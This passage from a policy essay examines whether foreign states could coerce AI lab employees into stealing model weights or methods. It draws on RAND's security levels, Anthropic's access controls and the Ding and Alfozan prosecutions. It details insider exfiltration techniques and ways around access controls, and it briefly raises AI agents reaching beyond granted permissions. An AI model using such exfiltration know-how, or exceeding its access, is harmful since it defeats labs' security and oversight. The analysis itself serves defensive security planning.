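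The most realistic column depends on what counts as exposure. If having any living parent or sibling in China is enough, 80 per cent may be more accurate than 50, because most people who took a first degree in China in the past 15 years probably have at least one parent there. The 20 per cent column suits a stricter test, which counts only researchers with a relative whom an official could hurt quickly and with little paperwork, such as one who needs continuing medical care, works for the state or has already had trouble with the police.

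The estimate also leaves out employees who are exposed in other ways. The other 620 employees include people like the man from Ohio with parents-in-law in Nanjing, and people who, like Greg Yang, come from China but took their first degree elsewhere. If 5 per cent of the 620 had close family in China, that would add 31 people and bring the middle estimate to 221. But some of the 190 will have no contact with their relatives in China, or will work on products that no foreign government wants. The number of exposed employees who could access the weights is likely to be far smaller than any figure in the table.

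Finding these people would take little spying. MacroPolo's staff used public web pages to identify the education and employer of 867 researchers, and Carnegie did the same for more than 10,000 with the help of AI tools. An intelligence service could copy the method, then match the names against university and household records that only the Chinese state holds. Its list would be better than any an American company or agency could make, because it would include who the researchers' parents are, where the parents live and what they need.

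### How much the number matters

If each person has a 1 per cent chance of complying, as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one would comply is 53 per cent for a pool of 76, 85 per cent for 190 and 95 per cent for 304. But if each person also has a 20 per cent chance of going to the FBI, and the first report ends the operation, the state's chance of success is about 5 per cent for all three pools. The size of the pool then hardly matters, because on average somebody complies or reports by the fifth approach.

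A large pool does give the state more choice. Among 304 people, it is more likely to find one who has a sick father, the right access and a reason to distrust the FBI, and that person may be far more likely to comply than the average. Each additional person adds less, however, because a state needs only a handful of promising targets. If a lab halved its exposed staff of 190 by hiring fewer researchers from China, it would lose a large part of its talent, and Beijing would still have 95 people to choose from.

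## What a single employee can reach

A threatened employee can give a state only what her job lets her see, copy or remember. At a well-run lab, most of the 190 exposed employees in the earlier estimate therefore couldn't hand over a model.

### Four kinds of job

Many researchers use a model only through an interface, much as a customer does, though often with fewer restrictions and months before release. RAND points out that most work with weights doesn't require the ability to read the whole file. Such a researcher couldn't give a state the weights, because she never handles them, but she could tell it what an unreleased model can do, which experiments failed and how her team's methods work.

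Engineers who run training work on the code and machines that produce the weights, so some of them can read the weights unless the lab has built controls to prevent it. They could also disclose the model's architecture and training recipe, which they know from their work. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because an engineer can memorize it and many more people need to know it.

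Administrators manage storage, encryption keys and permissions. Some understand little about how the model works, and a state would learn hardly anything from them about training methods. But administrators control who can access the weights, and they know how the lab monitors that access. RAND considers the code and settings that protect the weights as sensitive as the weights themselves. An administrator might be most useful to a state by helping its hackers.

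Executives rarely handle the files themselves, but they know the lab's plans and which methods its researchers value most, often from slides that staff prepare for them. They may also be able to order exceptions to security rules. RAND's stricter security levels require a senior executive, such as the head of information security, to be among those who approve any full copy of the weights. A state could get that approval by threatening the executive, but it would still need someone else to make the copy.

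The jobs overlap, especially at a small lab where the person who trains the model may also run the storage. Some people with access don't work for the lab. RAND recommends that any supplier whose employees could reach sensitive material meet the lab's own security standard, because a state could threaten a supplier's technician as easily as a lab's engineer.

### RAND's security levels and insiders

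RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), one for each of its five levels of attacker. The security levels differ greatly in how much they restrict the lab's own staff.

| Level | Main rules for the lab's own staff |
|---|---|
| SL1 | The lab trusts staff to keep sensitive files on company systems. It limits access to relevant groups and logs it. |
| SL2 | The lab keeps weights only on servers and records every sensitive action. The whole of the relevant development team may have access. |
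| SL3 | The lab stores weights in a few central places, restricts how staff can work with them, requires more than one person's approval for sensitive steps and caps the number of people with access. |
| SL4 | The lab builds limits on outgoing data into the hardware and occasionally tests employees' integrity. |
| SL5 | The lab cuts stored weights off from every outside network and supervises everyone who works near them. |

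SL2 doesn't cover insider threats, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a lab at that level. A lab could meet every SL2 requirement and still have dozens of engineers who could each copy the weights. Logs would help investigators afterwards, when a foreign government might already have the model.

SL3 is the first level that tries to stop insiders. Even authorised staff can no longer read the file freely. RAND offers three ways for them to keep working:

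- They can use a small set of functions that the security team has checked and found hard to abuse.
- They can run any code they like on a machine that releases very little data.
- They can work without such limits on an isolated network, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out electronic devices.

A cap on outgoing data can limit how much one employee can deliver. RAND suggests that an approved researcher might get a monthly quota of one gigabyte. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 83 years. A reduced copy might still be useful, so RAND advises labs to assume that the part worth stealing is at least ten times smaller than the full file. Even then, copying it would take about eight years, by which time the model would be worthless.

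At SL3, at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and several must approve each full copy of the weights. Nobody has permanent access, and security staff review sensitive actions before they take effect. As with compartments, a state that had to coerce two engineers instead of one would be much less likely to succeed and more likely to be reported.

The state might not have to coerce the second person, because a colleague might approve the request in good faith. The first engineer has a normal reason to make it. The rule's effectiveness depends on how well the approver can distinguish theft from ordinary work, which is one reason for RAND to add a separate review by security staff.

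RAND notes that many existing ways of working don't meet the restrictions, including the use of popular software for finding faults in models and for interpretability research, which studies how a model works inside. SL3 would therefore slow down some of the people trying to make the models safer.

SL3 is designed for OC3 attackers, such as disgruntled employees, rather than insiders backed by a state. A Chinese intelligence service that coerced an engineer would combine her access with its own specialists and tools, which would make the operation OC4 or OC5. SL4 is meant to stop most ordinary operations of that kind. RAND said in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

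### How many people need access

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a lab can't secure a model unless it cuts the number aggressively, for example to the "low tens". Others said this was unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile.

Labs have reasonable grounds both to restrict access and to spread it. Each extra person with access is another whom a state could threaten, bribe or trick, and a security team can know 20 people far better than 200. But a lab that trains and serves models around the clock needs engineers who can fix faults at any hour, and if very few people have access, the lab may come to depend on people who are ill, on holiday or about to resign.

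RAND's compromise is to set a separate limit for each kind of access. Its SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. This weakens the objection that a lab can't function with so few people having access, because most researchers could still use the weights without being able to take them. But RAND reports heated debate over the output limits. Some experts thought they would stop theft with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought they would hinder legitimate work and do little to stop theft.

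The experts disagreed even more about SL4 and SL5. Some believed SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the second group is right, a small access list makes theft by one coerced engineer harder but won't stop a determined state that combines her help with all its other capabilities.

### What Anthropic claims to withstand

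In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans for a stricter standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. Under the plans, staff would lose permanent high-level access to the weights. Anyone who needed access would have to give a reason, get a colleague's approval and confirm their identity with a physical device. They would then get temporary access, with the fewest permissions the task allowed. The company also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

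Anthropic activated the standard for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists two-person approval for access to weights among more than 100 security controls. Another is a "preliminary" limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which makes it easier to detect and block an attempt to move them. The controls are aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The company said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

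That month Anthropic also narrowed the range of insiders the standard was supposed to stop. The policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to Anthropic's record of changes, a revised footnote, effective 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

Anthropic defined "sophisticated" insiders by their access, not their skill. A critical online post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, quotes the definitions. A sophisticated insider has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. A basic insider has no such access and can't request it. Under the 2025 standard, Anthropic therefore claimed to protect the weights only from employees who couldn't reach them in the normal course of work. That claim would not have covered an engineer with access whom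 China had coerced, both because of her access and because a state was behind her.

This kind of exclusion means that Anthropic wasn't prepared to say its controls would stop a coerced engineer, which seems honest given that RAND puts state operations above SL3. The controls wouldn't necessarily fail, since two-person approval and limits on outgoing data would still hinder her.

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July and separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but its recommendations for the industry go much further. Anthropic thinks labs will probably need security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 once AI can do the work of large teams of top researchers. It also wants controls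 on every insider, including the chief executive. Those controls are meant mainly to stop insiders from using a model to cause a catastrophe, though the same monitoring and separation of duties would also make a model harder to steal. Anthropic says it can't commit to the recommendations on its own, because a careful lab that slowed down might lose its lead to careless ones.

Some of this work is under way. Anthropic keeps a public list of safety goals, updated on 19 October 2026, which it says are not firm commitments. By 1 January 2027 it aims to have central records of all its critical development work and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. By July 2027 it wants to have made most of a long list of wider security improvements. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. By October it had built prototypes, mainly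 to measure how much isolation would slow people down, and planned to run some of its models in isolated environments soon.

Anthropic omits parts of its list of goals from the public version, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections, but it shares the full list with every full-time employee. This is reasonable, since the goals need work from many departments, but it means that an employee who has never had access to the weights could still tell a state something about how the company protects them.

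We can't infer from Anthropic's rules what staff can reach at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. For example, if OpenAI still had the flaws that a former researcher described to Harris and Harris, its formal access lists would do little to limit what staff could reach.

### The senators' questions

On 29 April 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley asked nine companies for figures that would settle much of this question. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. The senators' nine questions, published by Banks's office, included how many people had "direct or indirect privileged access" to weights or "weight-adjacent assets", how many PRC nationals each company employed, how many of those had such access, and how the numbers had changed. Banks and Grassley also asked which roles, if any, were closed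 to PRC nationals, and whether each company believed it could protect its weights from China.

The published letter set a deadline of 26 May, although Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reported 20 May. None of the nine companies appears to have published a reply. They may have answered privately, since exact figures on who can reach the weights would also help an attacker. Axios reported that leading AI companies had also been giving Congress classified briefings.

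In August, Banks was still asking a similar question, this time of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: how difficult would it be for China to steal the weights of the most powerful unreleased models (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026)? He didn't mention any answers from the companies. This is only weak evidence that he hadn't received satisfactory ones, because he might have had reasons to keep them confidential.

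The questions about access are better designed than the one about nationality. By asking about indirect access, the senators included administrators and others who could enable access to the weights without handling them. But the letter didn't define "weight-adjacent", so two companies with identical rules could report very different totals. And because citizenship is a poor indicator of whether China has leverage over someone, truthful answers to every question could still leave the senators with little idea of how many employees China could threaten.

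### How many exposed staff have access

Without those answers, the number of exposed people with access can only be estimated by assumption. In the illustrative lab, 38 per cent of the 1,000 technical staff were of Chinese origin and half of those were exposed. If 50 staff have privileged access, and access is unrelated to origin, then 50 × 0.38 × 0.5, or about 10, of them are exposed. If 20 have access, about 4 are exposed.

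The next table uses RAND's three caps and repeats the calculation for different shares of people with relatives or assets in reach.

| People with access | 20% have relatives or assets in reach | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (limited output) | 8 | 19 | 30 |
| 50 (isolated network) | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 20 (able to make copies) | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The bottom row matters most for the theft of a whole model. If SL3 controls worked as RAND intends, people in the first two groups could work with the weights but not take them. About four exposed people could start a copy, but none could finish it without other people's approval. At a lab where any employee could reach the weights, all 190 would matter for this kind of theft.

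Origin and access may well be related. A lab might keep PRC nationals out of its most sensitive roles, as the senators' letter hints, which would make the true figure lower. Or the teams closest to the weights might have a larger share of Chinese-origin researchers than the company as a whole. If that share were 50 per cent, as on the Meta list, the middle estimates would rise from 10 to between 12 and 13, and from 4 to 5. If a lab lets AI agents work with the weights, the employees who direct those agents may also be able to reach more than their own permissions allow.

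Shortening the access list can't remove the problem by itself. If each person with access has a 19 per cent chance of being exposed (0.38 × 0.5), a group of 20 has a 98.5 per cent chance of including at least one exposed person. To make it more likely than not that nobody is exposed, the lab would have to cut the group to three people, too few to run a frontier lab's systems.

A shorter list also doesn't necessarily do much to reduce the chance that a single campaign of threats succeeds. In the earlier example, where 1 per cent of people would comply and 20 per cent would report, a state with 190 people to approach had about a 5 per cent chance of success. With 10 people the chance is still about 4.3 per cent, and with 4 it is about 2.9 per cent.

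A short list also gives the state less chance of finding someone unusually vulnerable, and lets the lab give each person more attention. A security team can't get to know 190 families, but it can tell four engineers whom to call if someone threatens their parents, and offer help before that happens. This could make them more likely to report threats. If half of those approached reported a threat instead of a fifth, the state's chance of success with four people would fall from 2.9 to about 1.8 per cent.

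The same short list would be very useful to a foreign service, because it would no longer have to guess which of 1,000 employees to study. Any colleague who knew the names could supply them, so the first useful thing a coerced employee gives away may be someone else's identity.

### Why methods are harder to protect

Most of these controls depend on the weights being one large file that a lab can keep in a few places, but the methods behind the model are scattered. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how a single training recipe can exist at once in code, internal documents and its developers' memories, so securing one version leaves the others exposed.

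Limits on outgoing data do little to protect an idea that fits in a few sentences. Two-person approval can control who opens a document, and a log may record who read it, but neither can stop or record an engineer describing it to someone over dinner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that a thief may need only one knowledgeable employee.

More people also need to know the training methods than need to read the weights. Engineers can use a model without reading its weights, but they can't improve a training process without knowing how it works. If 300 of the lab's 1,000 staff know a valuable technique, then on the same assumptions as before, 57 of them would be exposed, compared with about 4 exposed staff who could begin to copy the weights.

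The main remedy is to divide the knowledge into compartments. If the lab let only 30 people learn the technique, the number of exposed people who knew it would fall to about 6. At the second of the five levels in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study, compartmentalization is just an informal habit of telling only the teams that need to know, and it becomes stricter at each level after that. But AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so a lab that divides its knowledge too finely may make fewer valuable discoveries.

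Other measures intrude more on employees' lives. At the third of the study's five levels, the lab bans the use of personal devices for AI research, uses software to look for unusual behaviour and does spot checks. At the fourth, it restricts foreign travel, circulates false information to trace leaks, and requires staff to take holidays and rotate duties so that a colleague can notice anything odd in their work. At the fifth, nobody works on the most sensitive methods from home, and some staff may live on site.

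Travel restrictions, for example, can help and hurt the same person. If the engineer from the first example couldn't visit her father, the police in his country couldn't detain her. But she also couldn't sit with him in hospital, and the officials who control his treatment could still threaten to stop it.

The study's experts generally agreed that strong security was needed and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether a particular lab's secrets justified the disruption that measures like these would cause. Most of those with a background in intelligence thought physical measures such as soundproofed rooms were essential against a state, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

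Some methods, such as large training systems, are easier to guard because nobody can memorise them line by line. A lab can protect their code much as it protects weights, by limiting who can read it and watching for large transfers. But an engineer who knows why a system works could still save another lab months of failed experiments without taking any code.

A lab may also protect its weights and its methods to different standards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that aims for the fourth level for its weights but only the second for its methods, because it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights. That could be a sensible use of a security budget, but an engineer under threat who couldn't deliver the model might still be able to explain how to build it.

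## What the known cases show, and what the lack of coerced ones proves

The best-documented insider theft from an American AI developer involved methods, not model weights. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 to work on the data centres where the company trains its models. In 2022 and 2023 he copied thousands of pages about how those data centres work. His motive matters because several writers who warn about coercion cite him.

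### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Ding's method was simple. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, he copied text from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. That probably drew less attention than copying the original files would have. The government counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, copied over roughly a year.

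The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the documents. Some explained the design of Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and of its systems built on graphics chips. Others covered a custom network card, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that combines thousands of them into one supercomputer. A rival with these documents would still have had to get the chips made and build the data centre, but could have skipped much of the design work.

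While still at Google, Ding was also trying to start a second career. Around June 2022, soon after the copying began, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, named as Rongshu in Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). By early 2023 he was founding his own company in China, Zhisuan, and acting as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. That November he presented his product in Beijing at a showcase run by MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm. The Wire China (2026), reporting from the trial, describes the pitch as his attempt to become the successful entrepreneur he dreamed of being.

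In late 2023 he also applied to a government-sponsored talent plan in Shanghai, and wrote that he would help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". In December he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, and he resigned less than two weeks later. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says Google itself detected and reported the theft.

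When the Justice Department first charged Ding in March 2024, it accused him of secretly trying to go into business with Chinese competitors. A wider indictment followed in February 2025, and on 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury found him guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage carries a maximum of 15 years in prison per count, compared with ten for stealing trade secrets, and requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

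The law doesn't require a foreign government to have asked for anything. Ding's lawyers sought dismissal, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft, but Judge Vince Chhabria replied that the law contained no such condition, Courthouse News reported. So the jury's verdict didn't establish that Beijing had directed him.

On 20 August, less than seven months after the convictions, Chhabria overturned all seven espionage counts and left the theft convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The main weakness in the espionage case was that Ding had finished uploading the files by April 2023, while the evidence that he wanted to work with bodies controlled by the Chinese government came from that September and later. At a hearing after the trial, Chhabria had called it a "real stretch" to infer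 Ding's intent during the uploads from his later plans.

According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge found that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that he meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 he had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

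These findings are hard to reconcile with Mahmood's statement that a meeting with Chinese intelligence officers set off the thefts. If the officers had threatened Ding at such a meeting, his lawyers would have had good reason to say so. They argued instead that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The Chinese state's visible role in the case was a talent plan, and Ding applied to it himself.

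On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He also imposed a fine, which was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

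### A recorder behind a television at OpenAI

The second case is unresolved. On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025. OpenAI dismissed him the same day. Prosecutors allege that around 28 September he hid a microphone and a thumb-sized circuit board behind the television in a restricted executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the device about two days later.

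The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that Alfozan allegedly used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a recorder that would start when people spoke, let someone listen live and encrypt what it stored. Officials say the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). If so, the target was again knowledge, and the method required access to a room, not to the systems that hold the weights.

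Alfozan faces one charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. His lawyer called the arrest a surprise and said Alfozan was proud to work at OpenAI, according to Forlini's *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (2026).

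The criminal complaint doesn't allege that he spied for anyone, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). But when prosecutors argued against bail, they described several Saudi connections:

- Alfozan was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia.
- He, his wife and their baby son had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. Prosecutors say the Saudi government paid for the wife's and son's.
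- After that flight fell through, a member of the Saudi military booked the wife and son onto another one, to Qatar. The defence says he is the wife's brother-in-law, and that she left because of a visa problem.
- The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay the whole of Alfozan's bail, whatever the amount. Judge Alex Tse said the offer "seems like a blank check".

Prosecutors wrote that Alfozan might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government or both, and that more serious charges might follow. Tse first kept him in jail as a flight risk, then released him on $1 million bail on 24 November with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now," Tse said.

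Prosecutors suggested motives of profit and service to a government, not fear. If the royal's job offers were connected to the recorder, that would be recruitment. It would be hard to tell recruitment from coercion by contacts alone, though, because a government might message a citizen and buy his family plane tickets to help him, reward him or pressure him. A court could establish a Saudi link without settling whether he acted willingly.

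### Paid help at Twitter

Saudi officials have used insiders at a San Francisco technology company. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, two Twitter employees, Abouammo and Alzabarah, gave Saudi officials private information about users, including dissidents and critics of the government. Prosecutors also charged Abouammo with giving the FBI false documents about payments he had received from a Saudi official. A jury convicted him in August 2022.

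The link to a state is much clearer here than in either AI case, and so is Abouammo's motive. Twitter wasn't an AI developer, and the Saudis wanted information about their critics, not technology. The case is still a useful comparison because a government with ample power to threaten its own citizens and their families paid at least one of its two sources inside the company.

### Has a state threatened a lab employee?

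The writers with the best reason to name a threatened lab employee, including Harris and Harris and Mahmood, haven't named one. They probably would have if a court file or newspaper had contained a clear example, so the omission is some evidence that no well-known case existed when they wrote. It is weaker evidence against obscure cases, such as a lawsuit that settled early, a sealed case or a story that appeared only in a foreign newspaper, and no search could find a case that never became public.

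### Scientists who refused

Governments have pressured scientists outside the AI labs. In early 2011 Iranian officials arrested Omid Kokabee, a doctoral student in physics at the University of Texas, at Tehran's airport as he was returning to the United States after visiting his family. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison for dealings with a hostile government. In 2013 Kokabee wrote from prison that he had been jailed for refusing to work on military research.

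Iranian authorities arrested Ahmadreza Djalali, an Iranian-Swedish specialist in disaster medicine, during an academic visit to Iran in 2016, and a court sentenced him to death for spying in 2017. In a letter from prison, he said that Iran had asked him to use his contacts at European institutions to spy for it, and that he was being punished for refusing. These are the two men's own accounts, and Iranian courts convicted both of working against Iran.

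China has restricted AI staff in a different way. In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports to limit their travel abroad. The apparent purpose was to keep Chinese secrets in China.

Iran was clearly willing and able to use a scientist's visit home against them. But neither man gave the state what he says it asked for, and while he was held in Iran he could not provide it from abroad. To force a theft from a lab, a state has to let the employee go back to work, then rely on them staying afraid for weeks or months in a country where the FBI can offer help. Threats to relatives at home would therefore matter more to the state than threats to the employee's own freedom.

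Kokabee and Djalali are also known only because they refused and went to prison. A scientist who agreed to help and flew back on schedule would have had no reason to write a letter about being pressured.

### What a handful of cases can prove

The absence of coerced employees among the known cases counts against coercion only to the extent that coerced cases would have become known. A simple calculation shows how much. Call one position the high view, on which coercion lies behind half of all insider thefts linked to a state, and the other the low view, on which it lies behind 5 per cent. (Nobody has proposed these exact figures.)

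Suppose three such thefts have become public and none involved coercion. The chance that none would is 0.5^3, or 12.5 per cent, on the high view and 0.95^3, or about 86 per cent, on the low view. The three cases therefore favour the low view by about 7 to 1.

That assumes coerced thefts become public as often as others do, which is doubtful. A frightened employee has no unexplained money to spend. If the FBI finds her, it may prefer to use her against the people who threatened her, and then there may be no trial for anyone to read about. If c is the share of thefts that involve coercion, and s is how likely a coerced theft is to become public compared with any other, the coerced share of public cases is:

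cs / (cs + 1 − c)

If coerced thefts are a third as likely as uncoerced ones to become public, then 25 per cent of public cases should involve coercion on the high view, and about 1.7 per cent on the low view. Each uncoerced case then favours the low view by a factor of only 0.983 / 0.75, or about 1.31. Three of them favour it by 1.31^3, or about 2 to 1.

However, three is the wrong number of cases. Neither Ding nor Alfozan counts if we include only thefts from AI developers in which a court has established a link to a state. Chhabria found the link unproven for Ding, and prosecutors haven't charged one for Alfozan. A looser count could include both because of the Shanghai talent plan and the Saudi contacts, assuming the accusation against Alfozan is true. Adding Twitter would bring the total to three, but Twitter wasn't an AI developer.

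| Uncoerced cases linked to a state | Coerced thefts equally likely to surface | A third as likely | A tenth as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict count) | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 2 (loose count) | 3.6 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 3 (with Twitter) | 6.9 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 10 (hypothetical) | 613 to 1 | 15 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |

Each figure measures how strongly the evidence supports the low view. On the strict count, there is no evidence either way. On the loose count, someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should now give the low view a probability of 78 per cent if coerced thefts are as likely to surface as other thefts, 63 per cent if they are a third as likely, and 54 per cent if they are a tenth as likely.

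These prosecutions are prominent examples rather than a complete list, and more cases of willing insiders working for a state would strengthen the low view. But judging by the table, a longer list would help less than a better estimate of how often coerced thefts come to light. If coerced thefts are a tenth as likely to surface as uncoerced ones, ten uncoerced cases are weaker evidence than two would be if both kinds surfaced equally often.

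The result also depends on which views are compared. If the alternative to the low view were that coercion lies behind 20 per cent of thefts instead of half, two uncoerced cases would favour the low view by only 1.4 to 1, even if coerced and uncoerced thefts were equally likely to surface. Two cases can therefore count against the claim that coercion is the usual method, but they can hardly show whether it is rare or occasional.

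One well-documented court case involving a coerced theft could reverse this result, because a coerced theft would be far more informative than another willing one. If the two kinds were equally likely to surface, a coerced theft would be ten times as likely on the high view as on the low view (0.5 / 0.05), enough to outweigh three willing ones. If coerced thefts were a third as likely to surface as willing ones, one would outweigh nine.

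### Attacks that never become public

RAND's 2024 study of model weights reports that most of the highly resourced state attacks its experts knew of had never become public. There are presumably other attacks that no specialist has noticed.

This makes the true share of coercion much harder to estimate. Suppose that the two cases in the loose count are a fifth of all state-linked insider thefts from AI developers, so that eight others remain secret. The public record would be consistent with coercion in none of those eight or in all of them, so its share of the total could be anywhere from zero to 80 per cent.

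RAND's statement gives no reason to prefer the higher figure, because it covers state attacks in general and doesn't break down the secret ones by method. Someone who thinks hacking is the main route could cite the same statement and suppose that most of the secret attacks were hacks.

Even if most attacks are secret, we can't conclude that most secret thefts are coerced without knowing that threats stay hidden more often than bribes and hacks do, and by how much. Former investigators might be able to say how often an employee's report of a threat led to a public case, but nobody has published that figure.
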